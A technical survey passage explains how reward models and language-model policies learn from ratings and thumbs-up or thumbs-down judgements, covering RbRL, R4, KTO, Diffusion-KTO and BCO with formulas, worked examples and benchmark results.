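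Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Returns, the total reward from the task's own scoring rule, could range from −50 to 14. Average returns with STEADY were 4.2 points higher than with binary approvals and 5.1 points higher than with raw scores reduced by 5. Numeric scores therefore worked better than binary approvals only when processed with STEADY. The agents learned from feedback recorded on another agent's behaviour, so the experiment didn't test how people's scores change as the agent they are training improves.

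### Rating-based reinforcement learning

Judging every action demands constant attention. In rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), which White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, people instead sort segments one or two seconds long into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A reward model must then learn a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step from grades for whole segments. It does this through the segment's predicted return, which is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting slightly less:

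$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a segment of $T$ steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. The method rescales these returns to $\tilde R$, so that the lowest in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

The method then sets the boundaries between classes so that the number of predicted returns in each class matches the number of segments the rater placed there. If a person calls three of ten segments bad, four neutral and three good, the first boundary lies halfway between the third and fourth lowest predicted returns, and the second halfway between the seventh and eighth. A strict rater, who calls more segments bad, therefore gets a higher first boundary.

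If class $i$ lies between the boundaries $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, the predicted probability that the rater chooses it is

$$Q_i(\sigma) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}.$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when the return lies between the two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ sets how consistent the rater is assumed to be. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 and $k = 10$, a return of 0.5 gives "neutral" a probability of about 67%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, where $c(\sigma)$ is the class the rater chose:

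$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RbRL}} = -\sum_{\sigma} \log Q_{c(\sigma)}(\sigma).$$

The top class is most probable at the highest return and the bottom class at the lowest, not at their midpoints as White and colleagues describe. Multiplying out the exponent gives the same term, $-k\tilde R^2$, for every class, so it cancels. In the example, the probability of "good" is 74% at its midpoint of 0.85 and rises to 89% at a return of 1. The loss therefore pushes good segments towards the top of the scale and bad ones towards the bottom.

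The best number of rating classes varied between tasks. With simulated raters, more classes improved performance for a two-legged walker but reduced it for a four-legged one. When one of the researchers rated a running robot with two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight.

Twenty people without experience of the tasks then spent 30 minutes rating and 30 minutes comparing, in random order. The ratings had only two classes, so the study effectively tested binary approval against comparisons. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. People gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and found comparing more demanding. However, each comparison involves two clips, so people judged more clips a minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.0).

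RbRL can fail when nearly all segments belong to one class, which often happens early in training because most behaviour is bad. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with ratings from Gemini, a Google model that can interpret images. A training batch that contains only bad segments provides no useful boundaries between classes, and the reward model can learn to predict "bad" for everything. Comparisons are less vulnerable because each one has a winner and a loser.

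Luu and colleagues put segments from every class in each batch and gave rare classes more weight. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities and the rated class, so that one mistaken rating can add at most 2 to the loss. Under cross-entropy, it could add an unlimited amount.

### R4

Another drawback of RbRL's loss is that it pulls all segments in a class towards the same return, even if some are better than others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces an alternative, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL). Like the ordinal losses for language reward models, it uses the order of the grades without class boundaries.

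At each training step, R4 takes one segment from each of the $n$ classes, predicts their returns and ranks them from 0 to $n-1$. The loss is the mean squared difference between each segment's rank and its class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R4}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\text{rank}(\sigma_i) - c(\sigma_i)\big)^2.$$

Suppose segments rated 0, 1 and 2 have predicted returns of 1.0, 3.2 and 4.5. Their ranks match their classes, so the loss is zero, and it would still be zero if the last return were 45. If the middle segment's return were 0.4, the first two segments would swap ranks and the loss would be $(1+1+0)/3$, or about 0.67.

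Ordinary ranks change in sudden jumps, so a training algorithm can't use them to work out which small adjustment would help. R4 uses soft ranks, which approximate ordinary ranks but change smoothly with the returns.

The researchers prove that R4's loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that give every segment a higher return than any segment in a lower class. The rater's own reward function is therefore always among the solutions, which RbRL doesn't guarantee. The proof makes three assumptions:

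- The rater has a fixed reward function and sorts segments by return without mistakes.
- The reward model is able to represent that function.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks, although the researchers also prove a version that allows small errors.

The guarantee covers only the order of the classes. Many reward functions get that order right but can differ in how they score segments within a class, or in how much better they rate one class than another. Training on different ones could therefore produce different behaviour.

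Real raters also violate the first assumption. A simplified analysis in the same paper finds that, when ratings are inconsistent, the loss fits each segment's average rating. Fitting these averages still recovers the right order if better segments get higher ratings on average. But averaging the class numbers again requires assuming equal steps between grades.

In tests with simulated ratings, R4 did better than RbRL on all three tasks with a fixed dataset, in either learning speed or final return. The researchers also ran six tasks in which the agent received new ratings as it learned, and included three methods that learn from comparisons. The table shows average final returns, where 1,000 is the maximum:

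| Task | R4 | RbRL | Best method using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 and RbRL were roughly tied on both Quadruped tasks. R4's lead over the best comparison method on the first task is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and their results varied widely.

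The advantage over comparisons comes partly from using simulated raters. Early in training, they sorted segments into as many as 17 classes without errors, which gives far more information than the same number of comparisons. People can't sort so precisely. But R4 tolerated some noise. In one task, R4 with 80% of its ratings moved up or down by a class did about as well as RbRL with 10% moved.

They also tested R4 with eight people, who rated recordings of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Participants chose their own number of classes and could add a lower one if they saw something worse than before. They used between 4 and 12 classes, some of which contained only one segment. Participants often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns under the task's built-in reward. This could be noise, or they may have valued something that the built-in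 reward leaves out.

The study trained a separate reward model for each person, using 100 of their ratings, to avoid pooling these different scales. R4 agents reached an average return of 1,410 on the hopping task, compared with 724 for RbRL, and also did better on the reaching task. Both methods used the same ratings, so this is good evidence for R4's loss function, but the study didn't test learning from comparisons.

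Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), excluding the first three, who took part before the researchers added this survey. The result suggests that rating was easy, but there is no similar score for comparisons to show whether it was easier than comparing.

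## Learning from approval and disapproval with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. DPO can't use this rating, because the unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the first section cancels only between two answers to the same prompt.

A unary objective is a training loss that needs only one judged output per prompt, rather than a pair. A widely used example is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024).

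### Prospect theory

The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory explains why people turn down gambles that would make them money on average. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as the money they have now. Each further gain matters a little less, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If $g$ is the size of a gain or loss, measured from the reference point, its subjective value is

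$$v_{\text{gain}}(g) = g^{\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}}(g) = -\lambda\, g^{\alpha}.$$

In experiments with gambles, the median values were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. For someone with these values, winning \$100 is worth about 58 units and losing \$100 about −129. This person would refuse a coin toss that wins \$150 or loses \$100, even though it gains \$25 on average, because its value is the average of 82 and −129, which is negative.

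Prospect theory also holds that people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of rare events. KTO leaves this part out, on the grounds that nobody sees the full range of answers a language model might give.

### The KTO loss

KTO replaces the amount of money with an answer's implied reward, here without the constant $\beta$:

$$u(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

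The power function makes training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function $\sigma$. This has a similar S shape, steepest at the reference point and flatter further out on both sides. If $z_0$ is the reference point, the value of a judged answer is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(u(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if approved} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - u(x,y))\big) & \text{if disapproved,} \end{cases}$$

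and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big].$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much approved ("desirable") and disapproved ("undesirable") answers count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to the answer. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner. Suppose both weights are 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference point is 2 and an answer has an implied reward of 12. If the rater approved of it, its value is $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, and the loss is 0.27. If the rater disapproved, the loss is 0.73, and training makes the answer less likely.

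The reference point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, which equals the average implied reward of the answers the policy itself would give:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right].$$

An approved answer therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than this average. If training also raises the probability of many other answers, the reference point $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly improves. But the training algorithm treats $z_0$ as a constant when it calculates each update, so it never lowers $z_0$ directly and uses it only to determine where each answer lies on the curve.

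KTO keeps less of prospect theory than its name suggests. Its logistic curve is equally steep on both sides of the reference point, so extra sensitivity to losses can come only from the two weights. Which weight applies depends on the rater's label, not on whether the answer is currently above or below the reference point, and both weights are 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues also write that people almost certainly judge text differently from money. The case for KTO therefore has to rest on how well it trains models.

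### Estimating the reference point

Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require sampling many new answers from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the answers in the current batch, but matches each prompt with the answer to the next one. With $m$ examples, the mismatched pairs are $(x_1,y_2), (x_2,y_3), \dots, (x_m,y_1)$. The estimate is their average log-ratio, or zero if the average is negative:

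$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

Suppose a batch contains a question about eggs, a request for a poem and a question about tax. KTO pairs the egg question with the poem, the poem request with the tax answer, and the tax question with the egg answer. If the three log-ratios are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6, the reference point is their average, 0.4. If they are −0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the average is −0.2, and KTO uses zero instead because the true divergence can't be negative.

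Using correctly matched answers for the estimate is a problem because raters have labelled them as good or bad, so training pushes their implied rewards to unusually high or low values. Mismatched answers avoid this problem but can be very unlikely replies, such as a poem in response to a question about eggs. The policy's drift on such replies may differ from its drift on the answers it would really give. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that the estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards answers the person has recently judged. This analogy doesn't show that the two biases are alike.

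An experiment gives better evidence that the estimate is useful. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Developers can still use zero if they have already fine-tuned the model on the approved answers, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero. Critics consider it a weakness that all prompts in a batch share one reference point.

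### Updates that fade

Let $d = u(x,y) - z_0$ be an answer's distance from the reference point. Each update changes the answer's log-probability, upwards after approval and downwards after disapproval, with a strength of

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta d)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta d)\big).$$

The table shows this strength for an approved answer when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the weight is 1. For comparison, the second row uses the logarithmic loss $-\log\sigma(\beta d)$, which has the same form as DPO's loss:

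| Distance from the reference point | −50 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.0007 | 0.0105 | 0.0250 | 0.0105 | 0.0007 |
| Logarithmic loss | 0.0993 | 0.0881 | 0.0500 | 0.0119 | 0.0007 |

Both losses stop raising the probability of an approved answer once it is far above the reference point. They differ when the answer is far below that point, meaning that the policy has become much less likely to give an answer that the rater liked. The logarithmic loss then makes its strongest correction, whereas KTO's update is less than 3% as strong as at the reference point.

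Distances this large can occur in practice because the implied reward adds up over the whole answer. A 500-word answer reaches −50 if the policy makes each word about 10% less likely than the reference model did.

### Unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals

Suppose a developer has 1,000 approvals and 10,000 disapprovals. With equal weights, the approvals would contribute only one eleventh of the total weight. From their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights that satisfy

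$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of approved and disapproved answers. If $\lambda_U$ is 1, this becomes

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{1{,}000\,\lambda_D}{10{,}000} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2},$$

so $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. The approvals then have a combined weight of 10,000 to 15,000, against 10,000 for the disapprovals. Each mistaken thumbs-up also counts 10 to 15 times as much as a mistaken thumbs-down.

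The best ratio of total weight on approvals to total weight on disapprovals depends on the data. It was 4 to 3 on three datasets of human preferences and 1 to 1 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of judgements by a language model. Neither ratio gives disapprovals more weight, although prospect theory would suggest giving more to losses. The researchers explain that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for a task such as preventing toxic text.

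The choice of $\lambda_D$ can greatly affect accuracy. In one experiment with equal numbers of approval and disapproval labels, lowering $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 0.5 reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6% to 30.5%, and raising it to 2 reduced accuracy to 45.3%.

### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on seven Pythia and Llama models with about 1 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against answers from the datasets. When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without this step, KTO was significantly better for the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, partly because DPO made the answers ramble. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

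The largest gap appeared when they trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, on UltraFeedback:

| | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
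| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is much larger than its lead on knowledge or programming, and KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA. These models are now old and small, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

People also judged answers from another 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral. They preferred its answers to the dataset's own 72.9% of the time when it was trained with KTO and 62.1% of the time when it was trained with DPO, a statistically significant difference with 214 judgements for each version. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the gap was smaller (65.2% against 60.0%) and not significant.

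Most of the training labels in these experiments came from comparisons. The researchers split each pair and labelled the winner as approved and the loser as disapproved, which they call a "naive assumption". The better of two bad answers still counted as approved, and the worse of two excellent answers counted as disapproved. The experiments show that KTO can do well on the kind of data DPO needs, but they don't test it on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

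Two further experiments made the data more like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one, the researchers randomly discarded up to 90% of the approved answers for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so most disapproved answers were no longer paired with an approved one. With $\lambda_D$ at 13.33, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data. In the other, they kept only one answer per prompt. For Mistral, this removed 72% of the training data, but KTO's win rate fell only from 65.2% to 63.1%. DPO's was 60.0%, though the margins of error overlap.

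Both experiments still used labels from comparisons, and neither changed which kinds of prompt received approval. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that a chatbot that writes well but codes badly would get most of its approvals on writing prompts and most of its disapprovals on coding prompts.

### Whether ignoring hard examples helps

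KTO was meant to make up for a weaker signal with more data, so it is surprising that it matched or beat DPO when trained on the same comparisons. One explanation is that KTO learns less from wrong labels. If the policy has become much less likely to give an approved answer, the rater may have approved it by mistake. KTO's updates fade on such answers, whereas a method that concentrated on them would learn the mistake.

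But the answer may also be a correct example of something the model finds difficult, and KTO would ignore that too. To reduce this risk, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller $\beta$, which keeps updates strong over a wider range, and more passes through the data. They expect DPO to do better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions.

KTO also can't filter out wrong labels at the start of training. The policy then equals the reference model, so every answer has an implied reward of zero and the reference point is also zero. A mislabelled answer gets the same strong update as any other. Its influence fades only once training on other answers has moved its implied reward away from the reference point, or once the policy has learned the mistake.

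The best evidence for the explanation comes from replacing KTO's curve with the logarithmic loss from the table above, which lowered accuracy by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Removing the curve altogether, so that no updates fade, reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard to 6.1%. These results show that the shape of the curve matters, but they don't show that noise is the reason, because the researchers didn't check whether the ignored answers had wrong labels. Adding known errors to clean data would test this more directly.

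*FocalPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to comparisons. It changes DPO's loss to give less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly and more to pairs it already ranks correctly, the opposite of DPO's usual weighting.

### The theorem on contradictory preferences

Another explanation is that KTO deals better with raters who disagree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of raters, more than half, prefers A. The best policy under DPO then satisfies

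$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

If 60% of raters prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first factor is $1.5^{10}$, about 58. So if the reference model was 100 times as likely to give B, the DPO policy is still 1.7 times as likely to give B, even though most raters prefer A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update, by contrast, always makes A more likely relative to B.

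The result for DPO depends on the reference model favouring B strongly enough. With a 60% majority, B must be at least 58 times as likely as A, but with a 51% majority, 1.5 times is enough. The probabilities of long answers can easily differ by such factors because each is a product over many words. The result for KTO requires approvals and disapprovals to have equal weight, so it doesn't directly cover the weights of 10 to 15 in the example above. It also assumes that the reference point stays fixed during the update.

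Even when these conditions hold, the theorem compares where DPO training ends with only the direction of a KTO update. DPO also makes A more likely relative to B when training starts from the reference model. It stops, as intended, when the penalty for drifting from that model outweighs the majority's preference. KTO keeps pushing the model towards A whether the majority is 51% or 99%, although more slowly for a narrow majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that always favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

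Rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt produce the same comparisons and the same best policy, as the first section showed. In a related theorem, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that such rewards can still imply different subjective values, so fitting comparisons well doesn't guarantee that people value the answers more. The proof assumes that the reference point stays the same when all rewards for a prompt rise by the same amount. If people's reference point were the average reward for that prompt, it would rise equally and the values wouldn't change.

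### Later tests

Other researchers have found smaller benefits, or none. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons, Jung and colleagues found that KTO raised win rates only about half as much as DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its method beat KTO on the same dataset, even though KTO has more settings to tune. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025), KTO and four methods that learn from pairs all improved emotional-support conversations, and some did better than DPO. KTO was again trained on split pairs.

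To test how well training carries over to new topics, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to refuse harmful requests about cybercrime and then gave them requests about violence. When they trained OLMo-3-7B without supervised fine-tuning, 76.5% of its answers to the violence requests were safe after KTO and 58.1% after DPO. With supervised fine-tuning first, the share of safe answers after KTO was only 59% to 65%, depending on the fine-tuning data.

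KTO was also less likely to undo earlier safety training. After the researchers fine-tuned OLMo on a larger model's answers about violence, 95.6% of its answers were safe. Further training with DPO on labels made from the same answers reduced this to 63.1%, while KTO kept it above 95%.

KTO transferred poorly from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on summaries of Reddit posts, again without fine-tuning. A language model judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 79% of the time for Reddit posts but only 41% for news articles. DPO dropped even further, from 85% to 38%, so the problem isn't specific to KTO. Both methods learn offline, from a fixed set of answers. A model that was fine-tuned on the Reddit summaries and then trained with a reinforcement learning method that generated new answers during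 training lost only about 4 points.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom had worked on the original KTO paper, studied this difference directly in *Humanline*. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions with KTO, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when the policy generated its own answers during training as when it learned from a fixed dataset.

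All three methods did as well on fixed data as on new answers once the researchers regularly replaced the reference model with a copy of the policy from one step earlier and limited how far any one word's probability could differ between the two models. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, which suggests that keeping it frozen holds standard KTO back. The fixed data still had to be good. In a test with DPO, results were significantly worse when the reference model assigned the answers very low probability.

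Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, arguing that the changes make training reflect how people misperceive probabilities. But they assume, without testing it, that people misperceive the probabilities of text in the same way as those of gambles. Similar changes to GRPO also helped with mathematics problems, where training rewarded correct answers and human perception seems irrelevant. The improvement may instead come from using a more up-to-date reference model.

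### Images and other kinds of output

In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The probability of a finished image is very hard to calculate because it depends on every sequence of steps that could lead to that image. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, instead applies the KTO loss to individual steps. If people liked the finished image, training makes the steps towards it more likely.

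These labels came from comparisons too. An image counted as liked if it had won at least one, which gave about 238,000 liked and 691,000 disliked images. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this data and compared it with a version trained by a DPO method for images. The Diffusion-KTO images scored higher on five automatic measures in 52% to 78% of cases, and people also preferred them overall. Of the curve shapes the researchers tried, the S-shaped one worked best, as it had for text.

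In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) extended KTO to language models that refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing one word after another. The exact probability of an answer is again impractical to calculate, so they estimate a lower bound on its logarithm. Their reference point is the average implied reward of the judged answers in the batch, which needs no mismatched pairs or extra computation. Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided using judged answers for the reference point because the rewards of those answers are unrepresentative, but Jindal and colleagues prove that the average minimises one source of noise in their estimates.

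A language model judge rated LLaDA-8B's answers after this training above the original model's in 65.9% of cases on one dataset and 62.3% on another. Approved examples helped more than disapproved ones, in line with the weights recommended for ordinary KTO. The experiment shows that the method improves the model, but not that it works better than training on pairs.

Single judgements suit tasks better when pairs are hard to construct. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) gives the example of Werewolf, a game of deception in which players have different roles. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) supplements a program's pass or fail result with feedback on its individual functions. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to the transitions between reasoning steps to make answers more factual.

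Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, use this kind of training without asking anyone for a judgement. To teach a model one person's style, they treat that person's past writing as approved and other people's writing as disapproved. But other people's writing also contains things the person would want, such as clear sentences and accurate headlines, and without a correction, training would make the model avoid these too. The researchers therefore estimate how much the two sets have in common and reduce the penalty accordingly. Across five writing tasks, the corrected method consistently outperformed the alternatives they tested, including standard KTO.

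## Why single judgements need a baseline for each prompt

A thumbs-up shows that a rater liked an answer, but it doesn't follow that training should make the answer more likely. If the model's other answers to the same prompt are just as good, changing their probabilities gains nothing. The formula for the best policy in the first section makes this precise. Rearranged, it reads

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - b(x), \qquad b(x) = \beta\log Z(x) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

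An answer's probability should rise only if its reward exceeds the prompt baseline $b(x)$, which depends on how good the reference model's answers to that prompt already are. The baseline cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, but a single judgement isn't enough to determine it.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose the reference model has two equally likely answers to each prompt, and $\beta$ is 1. On an easy prompt both answers earn a reward of 1. On a hard prompt one earns 1 and the other 0, so the baseline is $\log\big((e+1)/2\big)$, or 0.62. The table shows what should happen to each answer, and what a developer would aim for with a single baseline of 0.81, the average of the two correct ones:

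| | Easy, A | Easy, B | Hard, A | Hard, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct baseline | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Log-ratio | 0 | 0 | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| New probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Log-ratio with a baseline of 0.81 | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.81 |
| Probability this would require | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

With the shared baseline, both answers to the easy prompt should rise to about 60%, which is impossible because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If only one of them is rated, as is usual in thumbs data, training can reach its target by raising that answer to 60% and lowering the other to 40%, although they are equally good. A real model has many possible answers, so the rated ones can all become more likely at the expense of answers nobody has judged.

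The baseline is never below the reference model's average reward. On the hard prompt the average is 0.5, and the remaining 0.12 of the baseline is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model to the best policy. In training on problems with checkable answers, *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses a similar relation and a learned baseline to estimate how often a model solves each problem. A weaker penalty raises the baseline. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the baseline for the hard prompt would be 0.93, close to the reward of the best answer.

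KTO's reference point doesn't solve the problem, because all prompts in a batch share it. BCO, DRO and QRPO handle the baseline in different ways.

### BCO: a classifier with a shifted reward

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), the method of Jung and colleagues, trains the policy as if it were a classifier that predicts thumbs. The predicted probability of approval is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - \delta)$, where $\hat r$ is the implied reward, including the factor $\beta$, and $\delta$ is a shift. The loss is the usual one for a classifier:

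$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{approved}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{disapproved}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta - \hat r(x,y))\big].$$

The justification is that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so pushing it down also limits the DPO loss. The proof takes one line of algebra. For any numbers $u$ and $v$,

$$(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{-v}) = 1 + e^{-(u+v)} + e^{-u} + e^{-v} \;>\; 1 + e^{-(u+v)}.$$

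Since $-\log\sigma(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(v) > -\log\sigma(u+v)$. Now let $u = \hat r(x,y_w) - \delta$ for an approved answer and $v = \delta - \hat r(x,y_l)$ for a disapproved one. The shift cancels in $u+v$, which leaves

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big) \;<\; -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

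The bound holds for any shift $\delta$ but is tightest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two implied rewards, because that minimizes $e^{-u} + e^{-v}$. If the implied rewards are 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13, while the classifier's loss is 1.36 without a shift and 0.63 with a shift of 2.

The ideal shift therefore differs from prompt to prompt, but BCO uses one shift, $\delta$, for the whole dataset, set halfway between the average implied reward of the approved answers and that of the disapproved answers. If a second prompt has implied rewards of −1 and −3, the common shift is 0, and both prompts again have a loss of 1.36. BCO also keeps raising the implied reward of every approved answer, including both answers to the easy prompt. It makes single judgements behave more like comparisons on average, but it doesn't give each prompt its own baseline.

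The proof also assumes that each approved answer has a disapproved partner for the same prompt. If approvals and disapprovals come mostly from different kinds of prompt, the sum of the two halves of the loss no longer bounds a DPO loss. The first version of the method, from 2024, corrected for this by estimating how likely each prompt was to belong to the approved set and giving disapproved answers more weight if their prompts resembled those with approvals. The 2025 version leaves this correction out.

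BCO is cheap, because it needs no second network and no additional answers, only a running average of the implied rewards.

### Tests of BCO

Jung and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o judge the results. On two datasets of pairs, KTO and the BCO loss without a shift both did better than supervised fine-tuning but generally worse than DPO. With the shift, BCO did about as well as DPO.

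This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the previous section, where replacing KTO's curve with a logarithmic loss made KTO much worse. BCO also uses a logarithmic loss, but its shift can become negative. The average implied reward of the reference model's own answers must fall below zero as the policy moves away from that model, but KTO's reference point can't, because KTO replaces negative estimates with zero. In one of the researchers' runs, KTO's reference point fell to zero early in training. The two teams also used different models and tests, which may account for some of the conflict.

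The researchers then used HelpSteer2, counting a helpfulness score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. DPO learned from the same answers in pairs. BCO beat DPO with all four models, while KTO beat it only with the two small ones. Two models that had already learned to follow instructions gave these results on standard benchmarks:

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
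| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| with DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| with KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| with BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| with DPO | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| with KTO | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| with BCO | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give the percentage of prompts on which a language model judge prefers the trained model's answer to another model's. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. Arena-Hard's margin of error is about two points either way, so BCO's lead over DPO there is uncertain. All three methods lowered the Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval.

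The thumbs also contained information that the pairs lacked. The researchers had removed pairs with equal scores, so at most one answer in each pair could have a 4. Since 38.65% of the 14,442 answers counted as approved, about 23% of the prompts must have had two disapproved answers. BCO could learn that both were inadequate, whereas DPO had to treat one as the winner. This may explain some of BCO's advantage.

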